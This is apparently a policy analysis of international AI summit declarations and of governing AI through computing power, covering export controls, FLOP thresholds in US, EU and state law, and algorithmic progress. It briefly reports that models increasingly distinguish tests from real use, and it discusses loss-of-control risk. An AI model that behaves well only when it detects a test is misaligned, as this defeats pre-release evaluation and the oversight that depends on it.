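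Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the statement, and their complaints were almost opposite. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that governments should put growth ahead of safety. CSIS reported that the United States also objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity.

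Vance did warn countries of one danger, buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", the German broadcaster DW reported. This is a national security reason, because the same equipment from a trusted ally would not have raised the worry.

Some observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. The government said it agreed with much of it. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The government's actions later that week give some support to its stated reason.

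### Why the UK renamed its safety institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

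The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government also narrowed what the institute would study. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to an official statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Sixteen months earlier, the government's discussion paper had put societal harms, including bias, first among the risks.

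Except on bias, the change was smaller than the new name suggests. Most of Kyle's examples are safety concerns in the narrow sense, because they apply to British models as much as to foreign ones, but the government called them security. If a minister later defends a chip control on "security" grounds, these examples would not justify treating countries differently, since only a danger from a particular country does that.

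Kyle's examples for the new name all involve people who mean harm, and none involves an AI system escaping control. But the institute continued to provide staff for the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition has a full section on loss of control.

The government also promised to "unleash growth" in the announcement's title. At the same time, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on ways AI could help the economy.

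### New Delhi: access in place of danger

The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, along with China and Russia. Published counts differ because the list of endorsers grew. It had 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February 2026, according to *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) by News On AIR, part of India's public broadcaster. By the end of May, the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

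A text that so many rivals could accept was unlikely to commit them to much. It describes each of the summit's main initiatives as voluntary, non-binding or collaborative. Governments mostly "take note of" these initiatives, which in diplomatic usage doesn't commit them to taking part. On security, they only recognise its importance, note the need for a deeper understanding of its "potential" aspects, and mention "industry-led voluntary measures".

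They said more about access. Under the heading "Democratizing AI Resources", they recognised the importance of making the resources critical to AI more affordable, so that "all countries" could develop and use it. They also linked energy efficiency to access, because cheaper systems may reach more people. "AI resources" must include compute, though they didn't use the word, because a country can't develop advanced AI without it.

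In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, *Fortune*'s reporter Nolan (2026) thought the declaration avoided the obvious difficulty. Nolan wrote that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Neither country committed to giving any of it up. If a country's problem is that somebody else owns the hardware, an agreement that access is important does not solve it.

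Some participants saw access to AI as a security issue. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital that depends on AI needs control over its "turn-on and turn-off button". Bengio said that countries that doubted their partners should prepare a Plan B, so that no single country could use AI to dominate the rest. Their fear, like the American fear of authoritarian suppliers, is about who controls the infrastructure, but in their case the supplier might be American.

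The companies also promised less in New Delhi than they had in Seoul. They agreed to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages. Both could be useful, and the added testing may catch failures that English-language tests miss. But neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, saw it as a good sign that the companies made any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control and threats to national security more urgently than ever in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

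If Brakel is right, the New Delhi declaration is a poor guide to what worried the 90 governments that endorsed it, because a joint text includes only what everyone would sign. The declaration does not show that these governments had looked at the evidence on biological weapons and found it unconvincing.

India had its own reasons for the emphasis. It was the first host from the Global South, and its technology minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Mukesh Ambani, whose company Reliance pledged $110 billion with its telecoms arm, called the cost of compute the main obstacle to AI adoption.

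### The plan for Geneva

The Swiss plans for the 2027 Geneva summit continue in the same direction, with somewhat more room for safety. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the two priorities the Swiss government chose on 12 August 2026: AI "as a driver of prosperity and progress for all", and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

The outline does not indicate whether "safe use" will extend to the severe risks that ministers defined in Seoul. The phrase applies at least as well to a hospital checking its diagnostic software as to a laboratory testing whether a model can help build a weapon. Before India's summit, the Swiss government had given other reasons for hosting, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise, the country's trade promotion agency. It wanted to contribute to the debate on regulation and to stress international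 law and fundamental rights. It also hoped to benefit economically by presenting Switzerland as a centre for research.

### What the scientists told the summits

The scientific review that governments had requested at Bletchley gave them better evidence on catastrophic risk over time. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition came out two weeks before the Paris summit. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), written by 96 experts led by Bengio, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning those from AI's wide use across society.

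The 2025 edition included experimental evidence about weapons that British officials had lacked in 2023. In new experiments, a model's plans for making biological weapons were sometimes better than those of human experts with access to the internet. One company responded by raising its estimate of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

That comparison only partly answers the old question about search engines. Turning a plan into a weapon still required substantial resources and expertise. The experiments also compared the model with experts, whereas governments mostly worried about how much a model would help a novice. Bengio also noted that much of the relevant research is classified, so nobody outside government can assess the whole risk.

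The experts agreed that the AI of the time couldn't cause loss of control, but they disagreed about whether it would happen in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but wanted governments to pay attention because the outcome would be so severe. The third position is the most useful to a minister because an unlikely disaster can be worth some expense to prevent, though the position doesn't settle how much to spend or on what.

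A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This is a problem for any policy that relies on testing before release, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass.

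In both editions, the scientists described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful. If they wait for proof, the damage may already be happening by the time they have it. The dilemma applies equally to chip controls, and uncertainty about a risk does not prove that a particular control would reduce it.

The Seoul ministers noted the interim report, resolved to support further ones, and named severe risks that closely match its subjects. The governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration did not mention the 2026 edition, even though it had come out that month and was showcased at the summit.

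The scientists' earlier concern about unequal access to compute did reach New Delhi. In 2025 Bengio listed a global divide in AI research among the systemic risks, and attributed it in significant part to that unequal access. He also listed market concentration, because a fault in one widely used system could hit banks and hospitals at the same time. The 2026 edition's chapter on systemic risks covers only jobs and human autonomy. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, instead calls for "fair access to compute and data" in a foreword to that edition.

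For the 2025 edition, the United States nominated Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, which writes the controls on chips. The 2026 panel has a Chinese nominee but no American one, although many of the writers and senior advisers still work at American universities.

### The United States: risks in a race

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump administration presented AI mainly as a race for global dominance that the United States had to win. On this view, the greatest danger was losing the race. Most of the plan therefore concerns removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, and selling American technology abroad.

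The plan still contains a fair amount about dangerous models. Officials wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks to national security through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They wanted the government to test frontier models for these risks and suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers. The harms are largely those on Kyle's list, and the screening would apply to American as well as foreign buyers.

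Officials also acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output. In 2023 the British government had concluded from this that such models are hard to make safe. The Americans worried more that the armed forces couldn't rely on them, so they recommended research into understanding and controlling models. They described no scenario in which people lose control of AI altogether.

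The plan treats compute as a strategic asset, which none of the summit texts do. Officials reasoned that advanced chips support both economic growth and new military capabilities, so the United States should deny them to adversaries and enforce its export controls more strictly. They also argued that it should sell allies complete packages of American hardware, models and software to keep them from buying from rivals. Neither policy depends on a frontier model being dangerous in itself. Denying chips to adversaries is a national security measure, and the sales to allies serve both security and trade.

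Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took the same line in New Delhi. He rejected centralised international oversight and told other governments that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best-in-class technology", with American products as the foundation. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supplies whose members include Japan, South Korea, the UK and Israel. India needs chips, so it made sense for it both to promote access for all countries in the declaration and to join a group meant to counter China.

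The US government changed its vocabulary again in September 2026, when it told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for all AI. Rishi Sunak had used the same term in 2023 for AI that might escape human control entirely. The title of the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence therefore does not show that the administration shared his fear. Later American documents may use the term in either sense.

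### China: risks and a fairer share

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, three days after the American plan. Its officials described AI as a potential global public good that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. They asked for risk assessments, shared testing, rules that vary with the level of risk, and ways to trace what AI systems do. They referred to misuse in general terms, without the detail on weapons that ministers had agreed in Seoul.

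The Chinese and American plans differ most on compute. Chinese officials wanted countries to build data centres and computing power together, agree on common technical standards for them, and help the Global South catch up. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of chips among the obstacles. American controls caused much of that shortage in China. Each country's position therefore suits its own interests well, since China would gain from sharing computing power and the United States from denying it to adversaries.

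China is right that many poorer countries lack compute, as Bengio's experts found independently, and the United States is right that advanced chips have military uses. But neither government's main argument about compute is about safety. Even if frontier models were perfectly safe, China would still want chips and the United States would still want to keep them from China's armed forces.

Despite this rivalry, China has taken part in much of the international process. It agreed to the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and nominated an expert to the panels for both editions of the International AI Safety Report. It has also been building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li proposed in 2025 and China was still developing in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Within about six weeks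 that summer, the G7 hosted the heads of frontier AI companies at its leaders' summit in Évian, France, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for a first dialogue on AI governance, and China prepared for its own conference in Shanghai.

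## The argument from frontier risk to control of computing power

None of the summit texts explains how a restriction on chips would make frontier AI less dangerous. Researchers have supplied most of that reasoning, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's dangerous capabilities grow with the compute its developer uses to train it.
2. Few companies or states can assemble enough compute to train a dangerous model.
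3. Governments can see that much compute and can deny it to people.
4. So by controlling compute, governments can limit who builds dangerous systems.

The conclusion is only about building. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.)

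Sastry and colleagues argue for acting before a dangerous model exists, because regulators can't reliably find every copy of a finished one. Copies need little hardware, and people can share or steal them. Watching only the most sensitive uses, such as power grids, wouldn't be enough, because someone in an ordinary office could use a model to design a pathogen and post the design online.

### Why compute and not data, algorithms or people

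Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled staff. Sastry and colleagues think four properties make compute easier to govern than any of these.

Computing power is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the building that houses it is usually visible in satellite images. Some data centres could be underground, though, and finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner is running there.

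Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Published algorithms and data are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed.

Computing power can be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but has no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

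Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. This last property could change, partly because the controls give a country that can't buy chips a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

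### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues separate three uses that a government could make of compute.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A government could require cloud companies to report very large customers, or join other governments in keeping an international register of chips. Visibility requires a government to monitor computing power, but not to deny anyone access to it.

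Allocation means changing who gets compute. An export control does this by keeping chips from a rival, and a public supercomputer does it by giving researchers computing time they couldn't otherwise afford. A government could also try to set the pace of AI progress by buying a large reserve of compute and deciding when to release it.

The simplest way to enforce rules about AI is to cut off anyone who breaks them from computing power. Engineers might also design chips that connect at full speed only to a limited number of approved chips, so that nobody could join thousands of them for a training run. Or a chip could stop working unless a regulator renewed its digital licence. In the most drastic proposal, which resembles the locks on some nuclear weapons, several parties would each hold part of a cryptographic key, and a large training run could start only if all of them agreed.

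Sastry and colleagues call the hardware methods highly speculative, and the co-authors disagree about which of their proposals, if any, would be desirable.

### What one large training run requires

The run in this example is again 10^26 FLOP, on chips that can do 10^15 FLOP per second, but the chips average only 40% of that speed.

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

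A developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish the run in 90 days. It could use fewer and wait longer, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A nine-month run would still need almost 11,000 chips.

Using Sastry and colleagues' figures for the H100, the 32,000 chips would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling. Renting them at $5.60 per chip-hour would cost about $390 million. (Sastry and colleagues put the cost of such a run at no less than $100 million, but their inputs give that figure for a run the size of GPT-4's, which was a fifth as large.)

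Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement halves every year, the rate the UK government reported in 2023, a capability that initially takes 10^26 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. About 4,000 chips could perform that much computation in 90 days.

A developer that can't get enough chips can therefore wait until it needs fewer. If it has one *k*th of the chips it needs, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it must wait log *k* ÷ log *r* years. The table applies this formula to a developer that can get only 4,000 chips, an eighth of the original requirement.

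| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Chips for a 90-day run by then | Wait for a developer with 4,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10^25 | about 4,000 | 3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 1,200 | 23 months |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | about 32 | 11 months |
| 20-fold | 1.25 × 10^22 | about 4 | 8 months |

The table assumes that chips get no faster, so the real waits would be somewhat shorter.

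### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers can't yet say which row is closest to the truth. The standard estimate, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, is about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the method of averaging. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run. Its forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

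Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It also explains why none of these numbers deserves much trust. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks (standard tests of ability) stop being useful too soon to show long trends, so trend lines are often based on only a few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless reading of its data could give an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, per year.

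There is some evidence that small developers gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations that improve efficiency more at larger scales could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If so, a developer with little compute would get only part of the benefit. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models depend on extending the results by another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and that may help small developers more.

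Restricting compute might also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that researchers have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest algorithmic advances. If that is still true, a developer short of chips can't easily make up for the shortage by inventing better algorithms, although it can copy whatever better-equipped rivals publish.

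### Whether capability still follows compute

The best recent evidence for the first premise comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It used a statistical model to divide the differences in scores among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, each company's own methods, and a remainder specific to each model.

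For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period had used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. Among all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even within one company, some models turned compute into performance more than 40 times as efficiently as others.

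The same data show that matching older capabilities takes less and less compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. A score of 15% is low, so this doesn't prove that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities is falling at the same rate. But it does show that training compute can be a poor guide to what a smaller model can do, even when it is a good guide to which model is best.

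Improvements made after pre-training loosen the link further. GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, Bengio and colleagues report, yet it does better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the saving to OpenAI's decision to put more work into post-training a smaller model. It also describes reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as an advance as large as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. (The Transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models.)

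The first premise is weakest for specialised models. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Google DeepMind trained it with less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-4. A narrow biological model trained with that little computation could be dangerous, and a control strict enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models.

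### How few the developers are

The answer depends on whether "enough compute" means a fixed amount or a share of whatever the leaders use.

The number of AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. There will be fewer developers than models, since one company can train several, but a rule with a fixed threshold meant for a handful of models would soon cover many.

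In the same projection, the number of models near the frontier stays small, with only about 11 of those released in 2030 using more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run.

Chips have also become more plentiful. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the 32,000 chips in the example would have been almost a third of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2023 but less than 2% of it two years later. They would be about 0.2% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world total. Plenty of others therefore have the hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP, even if they have other uses for it and may lack the skill.

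### What governments can see and deny

The third premise is strong for new chips but weaker after they are sold. Barnett thinks tracking production is considerably easier than finding chips already in circulation, particularly smuggled ones, which leave no formal records.

Even a government that knows where the chips are may not know who is training what. Most developers rent chips from cloud companies, and most research compute goes to experiments and other development work rather than the runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI found that final training runs took 10% of research compute at OpenAI, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, suggests that network traffic could help identify training without anyone's data being read. A cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic,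 while a cluster used for training typically gets its data from local storage.

Progress in spreading one training run across many sites could weaken this premise further. Barnett proposes limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade the providers' checks.

### When a model improves by working longer

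In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) challenges the assumption behind the argument so far, that a model's abilities are more or less settled once training ends. By Ord's rule of thumb, giving a finished model ten times as much inference compute on a task is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four tenfold increases in inference compute are worth 2.8 tenfold increases in pre-training compute, so the model performs roughly as if it had been trained with 10^27 FLOP. A regulator who looks only at training compute would greatly underestimate what the model can do. Few people could afford this much inference for every task, but an attacker might need it for only one task.

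Many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help. Ord expected developers to keep raising this limit, and noted that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

Ord was writing after reports that pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and he considered a future in which most growth in compute went to inference. The compute used to train the largest models has kept rising, so training has not stalled to that extent, but inference is taking a growing share. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving more to research the year before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Much of this inference serves more customers, so these figures don't measure how much more capable inference makes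 the models.

When models need a lot of compute for inference, measuring their training compute is less informative, but chip controls gain some influence over how people use them. As Ord notes, anyone who steals such a model must still find and pay for the compute to run it. A government that downloads an open-weight model faces the same problem if it can't buy chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening, but that governments also need rules for inference.

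### Preventing a capability or delaying it

Some people want to use compute controls to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Others only want to slow the spread of such systems, which can be justified with much weaker premises.

Barnett describes the preventive version, in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all AI chips, except small groups of them, into monitored data centres, and verify one another's compliance. The aim is to prevent training because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a finished model has been deleted. The weights of a leading open-weight model take up only about a terabyte, and the normal training process leaves copies on many chips.

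This version of the argument concerns a fixed level of danger, so it weakens whenever the compute needed to reach that level falls. Barnett accepts that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The proposed agreement would therefore go well beyond controlling chips and also restrict research into better algorithms, perhaps by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work.

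The case for delay depends on who is ahead. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, then after three years a leader that started at 10^26 FLOP will be using 1.25 × 10^28, or 1,000 times what the old capability then requires. The newest capability stays with a few developers whom governments can regulate, even as the old one spreads. Heim and colleagues rely on this distinction between old and new capabilities, which holds only while extra compute keeps producing better models.

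*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives some support for the claim that limiting compute would delay AI progress. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Under that assumption, if compute had grown half as fast, the rise from 4-minute to 12-hour software tasks between March 2024 and February 2026 would have taken almost four years instead of two. The paper states that its assumptions are contestable, and they exclude the possibility that AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more compute.

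A delay helps if people use the time, for example to repair software before attackers can find its flaws. The table above suggests that an eightfold shortage of chips might cause a delay of anywhere from eight months to three years.

### Privacy and concentrated power

Sastry and colleagues devote a chapter to how compute controls could do harm. Reports from cloud companies could expose personal information or trade secrets, and a store of such reports would attract spies. Hackers could gain control of a remote off switch for chips. The chapter also raises the concern that governments would gain central control over a resource that more and more of the economy depends on. Officials might use it to suppress dissent, and large companies might influence the regulator for their own benefit.

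They propose that governments leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, collect as little information as possible, and review their thresholds at least once a year. They would use compute controls only against harms so large that punishing someone afterwards would be inadequate, and would limit regulators' powers through legal safeguards such as judicial review. These conditions looked easy to meet in 2024, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips.

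Falling compute requirements make the first guardrail harder to keep. If the requirement drops tenfold a year, regulators who want to prevent a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today will have to monitor clusters of 32 chips in three years. A university department could own such a cluster. Regulators would then have to choose between giving up on prevention and accepting much of the surveillance that Sastry and colleagues warned against.

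Heim and colleagues caution that several of the report's 19 co-authors worked at OpenAI, and they call suspicion of a bias towards AI developers' interests "healthy". They also write that "some things are better ungoverned".

### Which premises each risk needs

Governments fear loss of control, misuse by hostile states and misuse by small groups, and the argument doesn't serve all of these equally well.

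| Risk | Danger grows with training compute | Few can assemble enough | Governments can see and deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Essential | Essential, counting domestic companies | They must see and be able to stop large runs everywhere |
| Misuse by a hostile state | Needed, but only to keep a lead | The state must lack another source of chips | They must deny chips across a border |
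| Misuse by small groups | Needed for the developers whose models they use | Already true of the groups themselves | Seeing developers helps; denying chips to the groups does little |

The risk of losing control of an AI system is a good argument for controlling computing power if the danger first appears in the largest training runs. But one uncontrolled system could be enough to cause a disaster, so a government has to restrain its own companies and be confident that its rivals are doing the same. Export controls alone are not enough because they don't restrain domestic companies.

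A partial control can still be worthwhile against a hostile state, because the government imposing it only needs to keep the other side behind, not stop every dangerous model. Denying chips also limits how many copies of a model the other side can run, whoever trained it. The weakness of such controls is that a large state, unlike a terrorist group, has the resources to spend years building its own chip industry.

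The argument applies least directly to small groups, which worried the governments at Bletchley and Seoul most. A terrorist group doesn't have $390 million for a training run, so it would use somebody else's model, or perhaps a specialised biological one that needs little compute. Governments can still use compute to identify the companies that train the most capable models, and make access to more compute conditional on good safeguards. That protection weakens as training gets cheaper, because a group that can train its own model doesn't have to get past anyone else's safeguards.

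## Compute thresholds and checks on chip use

Some governments already use compute to identify developers that might build a dangerous model. They set a legal threshold in FLOP, and any developer whose training run exceeds it takes on extra duties, usually to report to a regulator or to publish how it manages risks. The thresholds don't restrict access to chips. Because the duties apply equally to domestic and foreign companies, thresholds rest on safety reasons in a way that most export controls don't.

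### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Risk the law names | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about the training run, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health, including weapons help for non-experts and evasion of human control | Revoked January 2025 |
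| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | "Systemic risk" to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | "Catastrophic risk": over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | In force since January 2026 |
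| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Presumably 10^26 FLOP | Large developers undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Presumably as in California | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The entries marked "presumably" are inferred from the Illinois law's use of California's category, the "large frontier developer". In California and New York, this term means a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required.

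California's definition of catastrophic risk covers both misuse and loss of control. The harm can come from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The EU's much wider definition includes fundamental rights, so a European regulator could act on some of the societal harms that critics of the Bletchley summit thought governments were neglecting.

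On H100-class chips at the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,200 chips for 90 days and cost about $39 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need ten times as many chips and cost ten times as much. A run at the American order's biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP would need only about 32 chips for the same period. AlphaFold 2, the protein model, would have fallen below even that threshold.

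The American order required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, its main threshold, and on any computing cluster with very fast internal links that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100-class chips. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok-3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order still showed that governments could administer such reporting. That seems a lot to conclude from a rule that was hardly tested.

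### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized the whole approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is poorly understood and keeps changing, so fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

One argument against compute thresholds is that small models keep overtaking big ones. Hooker pointed out that Llama-3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B from the year before with less than a twentieth as many parameters. By the usual estimate, it also used about a fifth of the training compute, so a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have wrongly placed Falcon higher.

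Hooker also objected that a FLOP count leaves out gains from better data and from improvements that developers make after training with little extra compute. It is also not always clear which operations to count, because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their network for each word, and developers often train one model on the outputs of another.

When legislators set compute thresholds at or above the largest training runs of the day, they had almost no models above those thresholds to study, so they were guessing where danger would begin. Scaling laws don't help much with the guess because they don't predict particular abilities.

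### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They still defended thresholds, but only for choosing which models to examine more closely. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what the developer has to do.

The reasons for using compute thresholds are mostly practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The calculation takes little work, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a high threshold spares nearly all developers from paperwork. Other measures do worse on at least one of these points. The number of users, for instance, is known only after release.

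The two sides agree on more than it first appears, but they still differ over how much it matters when the threshold misclassifies a model. Heim and Koessler's defence deals well with harmless models that cross the threshold, since their developers fill in forms and run some tests, which is tolerable. It deals only partly with dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because nobody gives them the closer look on which the defence depends.

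This split fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute is a much better guide to the best models than to models in general. A compute threshold therefore works fairly well for finding the next unprecedented model but poorly for finding a small model that has caught up with last year's leaders.

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, and a developer whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. California's law has no equivalent provisions, so its coverage depends more heavily on the compute threshold.

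### What legislators have changed, and what they might

Critics of the European threshold want to move it in opposite directions, so no single number can satisfy them all. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically, which makes sense if the aim is to follow the frontier. Other researchers in the same survey worry about capable open-weight models that need far less compute, and one calls the threshold "structurally obsolete". Lowering it enough to cover those models would also cover a lot of harmless academic and business work.

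The EU Act lets the Commission change the figure but contains no formula for doing so. California's law requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition. Hooker proposed an automatic threshold that would cover some top percentage of the models released in a given year, along with an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A moving threshold would stay near the frontier, but a developer might not know whether the law covered its model until it saw what its rivals released.

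American states have instead added a second condition, revenue, which keeps the heavier duties away from universities and small companies as training gets cheaper. But a start-up with billions in investment and few sales could train a frontier model and still count as small.

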